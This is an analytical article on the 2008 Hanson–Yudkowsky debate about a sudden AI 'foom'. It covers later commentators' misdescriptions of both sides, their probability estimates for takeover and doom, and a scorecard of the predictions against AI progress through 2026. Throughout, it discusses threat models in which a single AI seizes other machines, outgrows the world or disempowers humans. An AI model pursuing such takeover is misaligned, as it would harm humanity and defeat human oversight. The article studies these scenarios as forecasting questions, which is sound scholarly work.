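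Hanson went on to argue that good laws matter more than shared values. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* agrees with him where people merely want different things for themselves, but says an AI that wanted people to be happy would in principle be far better than one that only traded with them. Hanson relied more on practical arguments. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he discussed David Chalmers's ideal of AI systems that provably keep benign values and pass them on to every system they build. He thought it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforced contracts, to preserve specific loyalties. A commenter objected that property is a social and political convention, so it cannot protect people if those who uphold it change their minds.

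A more recent proposal is to give AIs rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that humans and AIs can make many small deals that benefit both. *The case for AI property rights* adds that an AI with assets would put them at risk by revolting. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and buy them.

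These incentives are strongest while AIs still gain from dealing with people or fear losing a fight. They are much weaker in the scenario that worries Yudkowsky, where AIs gain almost nothing from slow human partners and can keep a property system among themselves after removing people from it.

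## How later commentators described each side

Later descriptions of the debate tend to present Hanson as expecting slow and mostly safe change, and Yudkowsky as certain that a small team would set off an intelligence explosion. Both descriptions have some basis in the 2008 posts but leave out a lot. In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn reread the debate ebook for *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom*, mainly to score the two men's predictions, and remarked that the "recollected mythology" of the debate differed somewhat from what they had argued.

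### How Hanson and Yudkowsky described each other

Some of the distortion began with Hanson and Yudkowsky themselves. On 8 December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the minds in Hanson's future were like humans but cheaper, and that they "aren't even any faster, let alone smarter". He also gave the doubling time of Hanson's economy as six months. Hanson replied that he had guessed a week to a month, and that he had explicitly discussed communities of faster ems. Yudkowsky, who had taken the six-month figure from one of Hanson's papers, corrected the post.

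In a June 2012 comment, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint in their ebook, Yudkowsky complained about "reference class tennis", his name for arguments in which each side keeps returning to its favourite comparison. He wrote that for Hanson "the one true analogy" was to the farming and industrial revolutions, and that in Hanson's view this made crowds of competing AIs living near the bare minimum inevitable and not worth fighting. Hanson replied in February 2013 that this did not describe his position well. The 2008 posts support him on inevitability, since he had put the chance that his series of growth modes would break at between a quarter and a half, but the low living standards do have a basis in his em scenario.

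Hanson gave varying descriptions of how long Yudkowsky's AI would need to take over the world. In December 2008 he said a few weeks and then roughly a week, in 2011 a few weeks again, and in 2013 a weekend. All of these fit Yudkowsky's phrase "weeks or hours". But on 11 December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that his argument did not depend on such speed, and that a foom lasting two years would still support it. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

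Hanson also narrowed Yudkowsky's case when he summarized their live debate of 2011. He listed six reasons Yudkowsky had given for thinking that powerful insights into the architecture of minds remain undiscovered, including the many known flaws in human reasoning and how far humans have surpassed chimpanzees. In 2008 Yudkowsky had also relied on the speed of computer hardware and on an AI's ability to seize other people's machines, neither of which requires a new insight. Hanson excluded the advantages of silicon and self-modifying code because every competing AI team would have them. This was reasonable in a debate about whether one team could pull ahead, but a reader who knows only Hanson's list will think Yudkowsky's whole case depended on architecture.

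### Sotala's summary

Kaj Sotala, a researcher who has written on AI risk, summarized the debate in a long chapter of the ebook dated January 2013. He grouped the arguments by topic instead of following the order of the posts, and added a few criticisms of his own. For example, he questions Yudkowsky's claim that star formation, unlike evolution, never builds on earlier results. He points out that most stars form gradually out of existing matter, so the present state of the universe affects which stars come next.

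The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström reviewed the ebook in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013) and called Sotala's 56-page summary of the debate competent and fair, which on the whole it is. Sotala avoids the common mistake about Hanson's view, writing that Hanson expected a "more decentralized and less threatening intelligence explosion" that could still be fast compared with present growth.

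Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put" the chance of a sudden takeover by one hand-coded AI at over 10%. Sotala writes that Yudkowsky "puts the probability at more than 10%", which presents Hanson's guess as Yudkowsky's own estimate. Yudkowsky corrected the figure to above 70%, but the ebook omits his correction, so someone who reads both the posts and the summary there will find the same wrong number twice.

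Sotala also accepts Hanson's account of how the two methods differed. Sotala's overview describes Hanson as relying on models economists have tested in many situations, and Yudkowsky as relying on a handful of events, mostly in the distant past. The description of Yudkowsky is accurate, but Hanson's forecast of the next growth mode also rested on a handful of events, and two million years of population growth are hard to measure too.

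Sotala's arrangement by topic makes the arguments easier to follow but hides when each man made them. His section on architecture and content combines posts from 2008, Hanson's 2010 post about cities and remarks from the live debate of 2011. In that section, Hanson cites an essay by the computer scientist Peter Norvig that appeared in May 2011. Anyone who wants to know what either man thought in 2008 has to go back to the posts.

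### Hanson as a gradualist

Bryan Caplan sided with his colleague Hanson in a 2013 post for Econlib, writing that if a superintelligence ever came along, it would arrive in a "gradual and decentralized manner". "Decentralized" describes Hanson's view well, but "gradual" misleads readers who don't know that he expected the world economy to end up doubling every week to every month.

Caplan was also surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. He described Hanson's view correctly, since Hanson wrote in 2011 that "future superintelligences will exist". Caplan himself doubted it, arguing that clever people do not seem to make themselves cleverer and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. The second argument does not contradict Yudkowsky, who wrote in "The Weak Inside View" that computation might shoot up to the limits of physics "and then stop forever". The two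 sides disagreed about how high those limits are.

Caplan summed up Yudkowsky's position as "This time it's different". Yudkowsky did believe that about AI, but he recommended the outside view for ordinary projects.

The blogger Scott Alexander most clearly portrayed Hanson as a gradualist in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Alexander wrote that Hanson thought AI would resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, with various people improving various technologies over "decades or centuries". This is a good description of Hanson's view of innovation, since he expected many contributors, many small improvements and no single decisive invention. But it is wrong about the speed of the transition, which Hanson had said would take a few years at most.

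The mistake is easy to make because Hanson compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which took a couple of centuries. But he measured each transition against the doubling time of the economy it replaced. If industry took 200 years to take over from a farming economy that doubled every 900 years, the transition lasted about 22% of one doubling time. The same share of today's 15-year doubling time is a little over three years.

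Alexander's range for Yudkowsky is more accurate. He wrote that the process could take from a few hours to a few years, "depending on what point you measured from". This allows for the two-year foom and fits Yudkowsky's December 2008 comment that it might take "some number of years" to bring an AI to its critical point, before the fast part began.

### Christiano as Hanson's successor

Alexander wrote that "the gradualist torch" had passed from Hanson to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who published the essay "Takeoff Speeds" in 2018. Hanson and Christiano both argue against a sudden takeover by one project, and Alexander says the essay revisits some of Hanson's arguments. But their positions differ more than his metaphor suggests.

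Christiano predicts a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Hanson's 2008 forecast might not meet this test, because he calculated that even if the next transition were as gradual as the industrial one, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change. The four-year doubling would therefore have to begin before the change was noticeable. A sharper transition, like the one to farming, would almost certainly fail the test. By Christiano's definition, Hanson may well have been predicting a fast takeoff, but one that many firms and owners would share.

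In setting out Christiano's case, Alexander also uses the Industrial Revolution differently from Hanson. He shows British output over time as a smooth curve on which no revolution stands out, and presents it as evidence that even great changes come gradually. Hanson counted the Industrial Revolution as one of the few times in history when growth sped up enormously, and inferred that another such speedup could happen.

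Yudkowsky had argued that small changes to an ape's brain produced an enormous jump in ability, and that the same could happen with AI. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple improvements in those abilities were still waiting to be made. Alexander compares this to a company with excellent products that has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales leap once it does, but a company that had been trying to sell all along would already have made that easy gain. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects their progress to be smoother.

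In 2011 Hanson had given a different explanation. He thought humans pulled ahead by accumulating knowledge through culture, and that this accumulation brings little benefit until enough supports, such as language and free hands, are in place. On this account there was a real threshold, but crossing it did not require a much better brain design. Christiano's explanation could be right even if Hanson's is wrong, so treating them as one position leaves out an argument.

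Christiano's and Hanson's probabilities are for different events, so they can't be compared. Alexander reports that Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff. Hanson gave less than 1% to a sudden takeover by one hand-coded machine. If, within a year, the world economy went from doubling every 15 years to doubling every month, that would count as a fast takeoff for Christiano, but it would have no bearing on Hanson's estimate unless a single machine had taken control.

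### Hanson as an emulation theorist

Alexander thought Hanson's position had become less relevant because it assumed that the first AIs would be uploaded human brains, while machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading. Häggström had also introduced Hanson mainly as someone who expected brain emulation. This fairly describes the future Hanson considered most likely, but not his reasons for doubting a local foom.

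Hanson did think emulation would probably come first, but he called his disagreement with Yudkowsky on that point modest. They were on opposite sides of the question, so if their probabilities differed only modestly, neither can have been very far from even odds. Hanson therefore thought there was a substantial chance that hand-coded AI would arrive first.

His main argument about locality, in "Wrapping Up", is about exactly that future, and his example of AI developers who share standards and content contains no emulations. Nor do they appear in the five reasons he gave in 2011 for thinking that powerful architectural insights are rare:

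1. Studies of innovation find that most value comes from many small improvements.
2. The transitions to humans, farming and industry seem to have depended on better ways of spreading innovations.
3. Older AI researchers say that new architectures are nearly always rearrangements of old ones.
4. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that knowledge, not architecture, was the main obstacle.
5. Most successes in AI come when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously.

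Some of Hanson's optimism about safety depended on brain emulations, or ems. In "Wrapping Up" he wrote that unfriendly AI was less of a concern in a world with ems, because AIs would have less of a hardware advantage over them. Developers could also model an AI on an em's architecture, making it easier to match the AI's values to human ones. These reassurances don't apply if AI arrives without ems, but his argument about shared progress still does.

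Hanson's 2016 book about a society of emulations, *The Age of Em*, probably strengthened the association. As 1a3orn points out, the book came after the debate, but people who first meet Hanson through it will naturally read the 2008 posts as an early draft.

### Induction and deduction

Häggström wrote that Hanson relies on induction, finding a past trend and extending it, while Yudkowsky is more willing to deduce new phenomena from mechanisms. He thought this difference was close, perhaps identical, to the distinction between outside and inside views. As a statistician, he found Hanson's series unconvincing because it had so few data points and came with so little explanation of why the pattern should continue.

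The description fits Hanson's series of growth modes well, but much of the rest of his argument less well. For instance, he explained how leads grow and shrink by causes such as leaks, shared standards and unequal resources. He had also objected in 2008 when Yudkowsky reduced the choice to analogies or causal models. Häggström also combined two steps of Hanson's reasoning, writing that Hanson used past growth to predict a switch to uploaded minds. From the series itself, Hanson predicted only that growth would jump. He had separate reasons for thinking that machines would cause the jump and that emulations would come first.

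"Deduction" suggests more rigour than Yudkowsky claimed for his method, which he had said produces only loose, qualitative conclusions. He also used comparisons often. Alexander noticed that Yudkowsky tells people to reason about how AI will work instead of comparing it with other things, yet keeps returning to chimpanzees and humans. Alexander also lists nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and the Wright brothers among Yudkowsky's favourite comparisons.

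Häggström was more careful about another argument associated with Yudkowsky. In a 1996 essay, written as a teenager, Yudkowsky had imagined AIs researching faster computers, with computer speed doubling after two years, then one year, then six months, and so on to infinity. Häggström had often used this example to explain the intelligence explosion, but he came to think that was a mistake, because an intelligent listener can easily find a flaw in it and dismiss the whole idea. He credited Yudkowsky with distancing himself from it in "The Weak Inside View". Yudkowsky did so in that post, but about two weeks later he used nearly the same arithmetic as an illustration in "Sustained Strong Recursion".

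Häggström ended his comments with a challenge that he thought Hanson had raised and Yudkowsky might not have answered. If writing takes up 2% of research time, a word processor that made writing instantaneous would speed research up by only about 2%. If thinking takes up 90% of the time and an AI makes it instantaneous, research becomes ten times as fast, but the remaining 10% then limits it. Häggström asked whether the two cases differ in kind. He allowed that an AI might also improve the remaining 10%, but asked why users of the word processor couldn't do the same. One possible reply is that better thinking, unlike faster typing, helps with nearly any obstacle, but how much it helps with slow experiments is an empirical question.

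Häggström described both men as "epistemically humble" and open to the possibility that they were simply wrong. He wrote that Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion reasonably likely, provided that civilization did not collapse first. This is an unusually mild description of Yudkowsky, but it is closer to the text of the 2008 debate than a description of him as certain would be.

### What the percentages measured

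Later writers have often attached a single probability to each man. In 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and broadly shares Yudkowsky's views. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira wrote that they had picked up where the 2008 debate left off. He put his own "P(doom)", an informal term for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe, at about 50%. He wrote that Hanson's position "remains shockingly different", at below 1%.

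The word "remains" conflates two questions. In 2008 Hanson offered his figure of less than 1% as the chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful, not as the total risk from AI. In the same post he listed as a point of agreement that machine intelligence would bring "almost unprecedented impact and risk".

Hanson's later statements are also narrower than the label suggests. He has put the chance of a foom disaster at "much less than one percent", because he thinks it requires too many unlikely assumptions. An AI would have to find a far faster way to improve itself, one that works across a wide range of tasks and over many orders of magnitude. It would also have to start acting as an agent with its own goals, and those goals would have to change radically as it grows. Neither a war between states over AI nor a slow loss of human influence to ems would meet any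 of these conditions. One reader reported that Hanson's estimate for all such risks together was anywhere between 1% and 50%. Another guessed that he gave 5% to a foom that destroys everything of value, which is much higher than Hanson's own figure.

Some people also infer from Hanson's advice that he sees little danger. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later and resources used now would not be available then. Someone who thought the risk was large but distant could say the same. In 2008 he had agreed that some people should already be working on friendly AI, a view he could hold while wanting fewer people to work on it than Yudkowsky did.

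The opposite mistake is to treat Yudkowsky as having always been certain of disaster. In a 2022 essay, he wrote that AI was almost sure to kill everyone and that people could at best "die with dignity". The essay prompted Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, to write *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, which warns against giving Yudkowsky's estimates extra weight. Garfinkel cites Yudkowsky's recollection that his estimate of doom in the early 2010s was "around the 50% range", and does not claim that he had always been so pessimistic.

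| Figure | Who gave it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| below 1% | Hanson, 2008 | one hand-coded AI suddenly goes from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful |
| over 10% | Hanson, guessing at Yudkowsky's view, 2008 | the same event |
| above 70% | Yudkowsky, 2008 | the same event, by 2108 |
| around 50% | Yudkowsky, recalling the early 2010s | doom from AI |
| virtually 100% | Garfinkel, describing Yudkowsky's view in 2022 | AI kills everyone |
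| below 1% | Shapira, describing Hanson's view in 2024 | doom from AI |

A probability of 70% is high for an event with no precedent, but it leaves 30% for other outcomes. Yudkowsky also thought that a foom could turn out very well if the AI had the right goals, so his probability of a foom was different from his probability of doom. Garfinkel has a better case about tone. He wrote that Yudkowsky's early writing treated the arguments as tight and decisive, and some passages in the 2008 posts do sound more certain than 70%.

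### The brain in a box in a basement

Garfinkel's post also contains the best-known version of the claim that Yudkowsky expected a small team to build the first powerful AI. Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky "confidently staked out very extreme positions" in the 2008 debate. He illustrated them with a long quotation in which a programming team much like those of the time gains some deep insights, goes "down into their basement", and builds an AI that can reprogram itself.

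Garfinkel's quotation is genuine, but Yudkowsky said it in the live debate of June 2011. Garfinkel cites page 436 of the ebook, which falls within the transcript of that debate (pages 431 to 492). The motion that evening also differed from the claim of 1 December 2008. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky said he had taken the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" from someone else. In Sotala's summary, "a basement AI taking over the world" is part of Hanson's argument and describes the kind of outcome Hanson did not expect.

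Garfinkel is still right about the substance. On 11 December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that "a small pool of programmer-teachers" and later a large pool of online data would be enough to teach a well-designed mind. As 1a3orn points out, he also guessed that month that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. Yudkowsky therefore expected a small team with modest computers. He did not claim this on 1 December, however, and in his 2013 report he wrote that he could not rule out a large agency developing an AI on huge amounts of hardware.

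Garfinkel's second example is less fair. He wrote that Yudkowsky, when pressed by Hanson, suggested that economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week, once the AI had nanotechnology. But it was Hanson who came up with that number. He reckoned that an AI able to take over a world of about ten billion people would have to be about ten orders of magnitude more capable than one person, and he assumed it would start far below the human level. Yudkowsky answered that twenty orders of magnitude in a week "doesn't sound right", except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He suggested instead some years to reach a critical point, two to six orders of magnitude from there to nanotechnology, and "some more" after that.

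Garfinkel kept the exception but left out the rejection and the slower timetable. The measure also came from Hanson, who explained after Yudkowsky's reply that he meant something like economic product. A few paragraphs later, Garfinkel called a jump of more than a dozen orders of magnitude in output Yudkowsky's "prediction", and said it was extreme enough to need very strong justification. The size of the jump separates the two men less than Garfinkel implied. At the fast end of Hanson's own forecast, the world economy would double every week. A year of such growth would multiply it by 2^52, which is more than fifteen orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky's distinctive claim was that one system might produce this growth by itself.

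Garfinkel called the justifications in the pro-foom essays very weak and listed the four that had stood out to him, including that a person's genome fits into less than a gigabyte and that the brain does not look very complicated. He gives page numbers for three of the four, all from the live debate rather than the essays. His list omits the arguments that Yudkowsky developed at most length in the 2008 essays, about what happens when a mind can redesign the process that produced it and why AIs with different designs could not easily share what they learn.

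Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked, admitted that he had not fully read some of the works he described or had not read them recently, and put the chance that he would later want to correct something at about 50%. In the discussion that followed, he said he did not want to defend the idea that Hanson had performed very well in the debate.

### A dispute about a dispute

Christiano has also cited page 436. In a discussion of how well Yudkowsky understands how scientific fields work, he wrote that the most relevant predictions he knew of were "incorrectly predicting that physicists would be wrong" about the Higgs boson and "expressing the view that real AI would likely emerge from a small group". In 2025 a writer who defended the foom scenario reported that Christiano had called the small-group view a failed prediction. A reader objected that "incorrectly" applied only to the Higgs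 boson. The writer agreed that the summary was inaccurate and changed it to say that Christiano had cited the view as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement.

The reader was right about the grammar. The revised wording is also a fair reading of the passage, because there would be little reason to mention the view there unless it counted against Yudkowsky. They also discussed Christiano's remark that nine people taking over the world with AI looked "even more improbable and crazy than it did then". The reader found it unclear whether Christiano considered the idea crazy or only less plausible than before.

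By this stage, people were arguing about a summary of Christiano's summary of something Yudkowsky had said in 2011. The claim of 1 December 2008 did not come up, although it matters for Christiano's conclusion. Christiano wrote that the original debate was about whether a small group could quickly take over the world, and that people were now asking whether a company worth $10 trillion could grow explosively to $300 trillion. He thought these were completely different questions, and they are if the basement is essential to the claim. But a company that grew thirtyfold in a few weeks because its AI had outstripped all others would be a clear case of what Yudkowsky called a "fast, local increase in capability" in 2008.

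### Why the descriptions differ from the posts

The most obvious explanation for the misreadings is the length of the debate. The ebook has more than 700 pages, and even careful readers skip some of them. 1a3orn admitted to skimming the parts about the origin of life and the morality of taking over the world. But the origin-of-life part contains much of Yudkowsky's theory of optimization, and in the other he explains what he wanted an AI to do. 1a3orn also describes Hanson's view in Yudkowsky's words, taken from a passage where Yudkowsky warned that he might have Hanson's view wrong.

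Many of the errors make the two men look further apart than they were. Hanson is described as expecting slower change and worrying less than he did, and Yudkowsky as expecting faster change with more certainty. The book's length explains why people leave things out, but not this pattern, which probably comes partly from selective rereading. Someone who returns to the book for an example of an extreme position will find the basement and the twenty orders of magnitude, and is less likely to notice a comment saying that a foom could take two years.

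The ebook makes such errors easier because it puts posts from 2008, a talk from 2011 and a technical report from 2013 under one title with one set of page numbers. Garfinkel and Christiano both cited page 436, but readers have to check the chapter to see that the page belongs to the live debate.

Hanson's and Yudkowsky's later opinions have also affected how commentators describe the debate. Hanson's book on emulations makes his earlier case seem to depend on them, and Yudkowsky's despair in 2022 makes his 70% look like certainty. The evidence for this effect is circumstantial, and Garfinkel's own account suggests another cause. He said that his doubts about Yudkowsky's track record went back a few years, to when he read old papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions, and that he decided to write about them publicly after the 2022 essay.

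None of these causes can explain Yudkowsky's mistake of 8 December 2008, when he wrote that the minds in Hanson's future were no faster than people. The ebook did not exist yet, and Hanson had published "Emulations Go Foom" only sixteen days earlier. Yudkowsky was explaining what he thought was wrong with Hanson's picture, and he described it by what it lacked compared with his own.

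## Checking the predictions against AI up to 2026

Nobody can yet say whether the claim of 1 December 2008 is true. No AI has gone from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful in a few weeks, and nobody has shown that none ever will. But Hanson and Yudkowsky also made many smaller predictions about how AI would develop before any such jump, and there is now evidence on most of them.

### 1a3orn's scorecard

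In 2023, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom* compared these smaller predictions with fifteen years of AI research. To avoid cherry-picking, 1a3orn took predictions only from the debate ebook and mostly kept those that one of the men had repeated and that later events had clearly tested. 1a3orn gave the point for each prediction to the man whose followers would have been less surprised by what happened.

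Most of the later events concern neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting a very large set of numbers called weights. The transformer, a network design from 2017, underlies most language models. Each prediction in the table is phrased as a claim that Yudkowsky affirms and Hanson denies.

| Prediction | 1a3orn's verdict | Main evidence in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising route to machine intelligence | Yudkowsky | the leading AI systems had no need of Cyc's knowledge |
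| AI will arrive before brain emulation | Yudkowsky, slightly | AI had advanced quickly, while emulation looked as distant as in 2008 |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | developers adapt trained networks to new tasks |
| Improvements to one AI will seldom help another | Hanson | a better transformer helps with text, speech and images alike |
| Algorithms matter far more than computing power | Hanson | progress depended on ever larger computers |
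| Human content matters little beside the right architecture | too unclear to call | a Go program needed none, but language models need a great deal |
| A few big insights separate AI from the human level | Hanson, on one reading | GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in many small ways |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better, though weighting the items differently could make it a tie or a clear win for Hanson. The first five verdicts seemed fairly easy to reach, and the last two much harder. The easy verdicts are not fully independent, because both verdicts on sharing follow from Hanson's expectation that AI developers would settle on common designs. If those two count as one, Hanson and Yudkowsky each win two of the easy items.

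Computing power was probably the most important item. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition network, was trained on graphics chips, which made it possible to train a much larger network in about a week. From then until 2020, by 1a3orn's account, the computing power used to train AI doubled every six months, growing about 65,000 times. Hanson had written that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. This describes AlexNet well, but he wrote it in 2011, only a year earlier, and not in the 2008 posts.

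Yudkowsky had expected algorithms to matter most, which was wrong as a forecast of how people would build AI. In 2021 he told Ngo that recent successes had needed so much computing power because of the researchers' mental limits, not because of a basic fact about computer science. He may be right about that, and someone may yet run a human-level mind on an old desktop computer.

1a3orn also thought the results favoured Hanson's rule that forecasters should rely on abstractions that have already proved useful. Using only economics, Hanson had predicted that AI designs would converge and that rivals would benefit from one another's progress. Yudkowsky based his predictions about computing power on human evolution and skull size, and they mostly failed. This supports the rule, but it comes from only a few predictions, and Yudkowsky correctly rejected Cyc without relying on tested economic models.

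### Scores that depend on a word

Several readers of the review scored the same items the opposite way. Most of them accepted the facts in the table but interpreted the predictions differently.

The evidence on "content" supports Hanson if the word means anything a machine learns from people. Developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written, and 1a3orn noted that the 2023 paper on Google's PaLM 2 model credited more people with work on data than on architecture. The same systems count against Hanson if "content" means knowledge that engineers enter by hand. In "I Heart Cyc" he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed. By 2023 Cyc's makers claimed 25 million hand-coded statements, and the leading language models did not need them. Hanson had acknowledged in 2011 that Cyc might have too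 little content, or the wrong kind.

Hanson's own definition from 2008, small features that people can add or replace one at a time, does not exactly fit either reading. The documents in a training set are modular in this way, but the trained network is not, because it spreads what it has learned over weights that each serve many purposes. The prediction that 1a3orn attributes to Yudkowsky also goes further than some of what he wrote. In December 2008 he too expected a well-designed mind to learn from a large pool of online data.

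Verdicts on sharing depend on what is being shared. Researchers share methods, as Hanson expected. They publish papers and code, and most of the field has converged on transformers. But one commenter thought Yudkowsky was right on this point, because developers mostly train each new system from scratch and reuse very little of the old one. Another doubted that anyone could teach two networks different facts and then easily combine the networks.

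1a3orn pointed out that developers can merge two networks by averaging their weights, and concluded that the networks' thoughts are not in different languages after all. Commenters replied that averaging works when the networks start from the same weights and share the early part of their training. Even if the two AIs in Yudkowsky's apple example run the same code, they have learned separately, and averaging tends to fail in that case. Hanson was therefore right that human developers would pool their methods, and Yudkowsky was mostly right that finished systems would not easily swap what they had learned.

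The fourth item in the table has a similar problem. Yudkowsky was writing about changes an AI makes to its own code, whereas 1a3orn scored improvements made by human researchers. No AI has yet rewritten itself extensively enough to test the original prediction. But Yudkowsky had said that improvements would stay local if AI projects kept using incompatible designs. That has largely not happened, which weakens his argument, though its conclusion is still untested.

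The word "insight" also made the predictions hard to check. In the 2011 live debate, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated AI from human ability, possibly only one or two. Hanson expected tools to need thousands of small ones. 1a3orn cited a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 because of a hundred small improvements. A commenter replied that the idea behind the transformer is very simple and that GPT-4 was mostly GPT-3 with much more computing power and a lot of engineering. Both can be right, because the finished design may take only a few ideas to describe even though many people had to solve small problems to make it work.

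Yudkowsky recalled in 2021 that he had also told Hanson that people design cars without a special part of the brain for cars, which hinted that one general design could handle many fields. Language models strongly support that argument, but it may never have been part of the debate. 1a3orn searched the ebook for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument.

The dispute about computing power remains even when the terms are clear. One commenter imagined sending the researchers of 2008 either today's chips or today's papers, and thought the papers would have helped them more. Another argued that algorithms had been improving faster than computing power. Others pointed out that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, and that by 2023 a laptop could run a language model. The reply was that models small enough for a laptop were much weaker than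 the best ones, and that Yudkowsky had been talking about a mind at human level.

One reader later commented on the review that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting if people still argue over how it came out after its time has passed. That criticism is fair for "content" and "insights", which neither man defined tightly enough for later events to decide between them, but too harsh for Cyc and computing power, on which the 2008–13 texts are fairly plain.

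### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and Hanson began arguing about how the predictions had held up well before 1a3orn's review. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky wrote that progress in Go confirmed his side of the debate. Hanson replied that a single innovation can make a big difference to a product, but that such steps are rare and most of the value comes from many small ones.

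In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. The earlier program had learned partly from expert human games and used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks and trained without human games. It ran on four of Google's specialized chips and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo.

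Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, drew three conclusions from this. First, centuries of human knowledge about Go had turned out to be unnecessary, although Hanson had expected the need for accumulated knowledge to hold AI back. Second, a single laboratory had pulled ahead with a simple design, without buying components from a market of specialized suppliers. Third, Go programs had gone from much weaker than professionals to much stronger in two years, without self-improvement in the sense used in the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen this, and he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress because reality had been more extreme than his own position.

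Hanson replied that the question was whether one system could outgrow the world across tasks as varied as those in the whole economy. Computer science had long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another. He thought most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, whose details matter more than the overall architecture. Averaged over all fields, AI progress had been slow, and he thought human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

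Hanson was right about how little Go could show. A Go program can play any number of games, and the rules determine who won each one. A program that runs a business or treats a patient gets far less practice, and it is often unclear whether it did well. 1a3orn added that DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which is much messier than Go, had needed human games to get started. 1a3orn said the same of OpenAI's Dota 2 program, but this is wrong, since OpenAI announced in 2018 that it had trained the program by self-play from random weights, without human data.

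The argument about a single laboratory soon failed. Yudkowsky had suggested that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason must be Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both. Others built it within a year. Volunteers started an open version, Leela Zero, and Facebook released its own, ELF OpenGo, in 2018.

Hanson's expectation that simple tools would not be enough has fared worse. In 2017, a reader who leaned towards Hanson's view said he would shift strongly towards Yudkowsky's if AI systems built up a long record of becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Early language models later came close to providing that record. OpenAI's GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but was much larger, and it could do many more kinds of task. But Hanson had also said that finding the last tool needed would not let one team outgrow everyone else. GPT-3 did not let OpenAI do so,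 although it was far from the last tool.

### The participants' later verdicts

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky claimed that events since the debate had matched his views better than Hanson's. He thought AlphaGo and its successors had surprised people who held Hanson's view, and that those people could always find a smooth trend afterwards that made the results seem unsurprising.

A reader objected that this was not a real forecasting record, because neither man had stated probabilities for events that anyone could check. Christiano suspected that he and Yudkowsky might make the same predictions about the next few years, and said that if so, Yudkowsky should not later present those years as proof of his own view. He offered to bet on almost anything and named several questions on which he expected Yudkowsky to do worse, including how far ahead of its rivals DeepMind was.

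Memory is unreliable evidence of who was surprised. Yudkowsky recalled that skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and that he had not disagreed at the time. A reader checked two public forecasting sites and found that their forecasts just before the match were 65% and 64%. Yudkowsky may have had another source in mind, but if those sites are representative, people roughly expected the victory by then, and the surprise was how quickly Go programs had reached that level.

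Yudkowsky also conceded that during the 2010s deep learning (the training of large neural networks with many layers) had scaled up and generalized much faster and earlier than he had argued in 2008. He said that reality lay beyond his own end of the "Eliezer-Robin spectrum", which meant his view had been too close to Hanson's.

The concession is fair, but a single spectrum leaves out part of the record. Simple designs proved more general than either man had expected, which favors Yudkowsky, but the evidence on computing power and the sharing of methods favors Hanson. Yudkowsky himself noted that if AI can reach or pass human ability simply because developers scale it up, it does not need recursive self-improvement to get there, which weakens the foom scenario. He also found it more plausible that the world might spend some time with AI that is interesting but short of superintelligence.

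According to AI Impacts, Hanson said in 2019 that examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system could change his view of intelligence, especially evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains. He also suggested tracking the automation of American jobs as a measure of AI progress. Employers can take years to reorganize around a new technology, so this measure will usually lag behind tests of what AI can do. Someone who follows job figures could therefore disagree for years with someone who follows test scores about how far AI has come, much as Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about whether to measure output or design.

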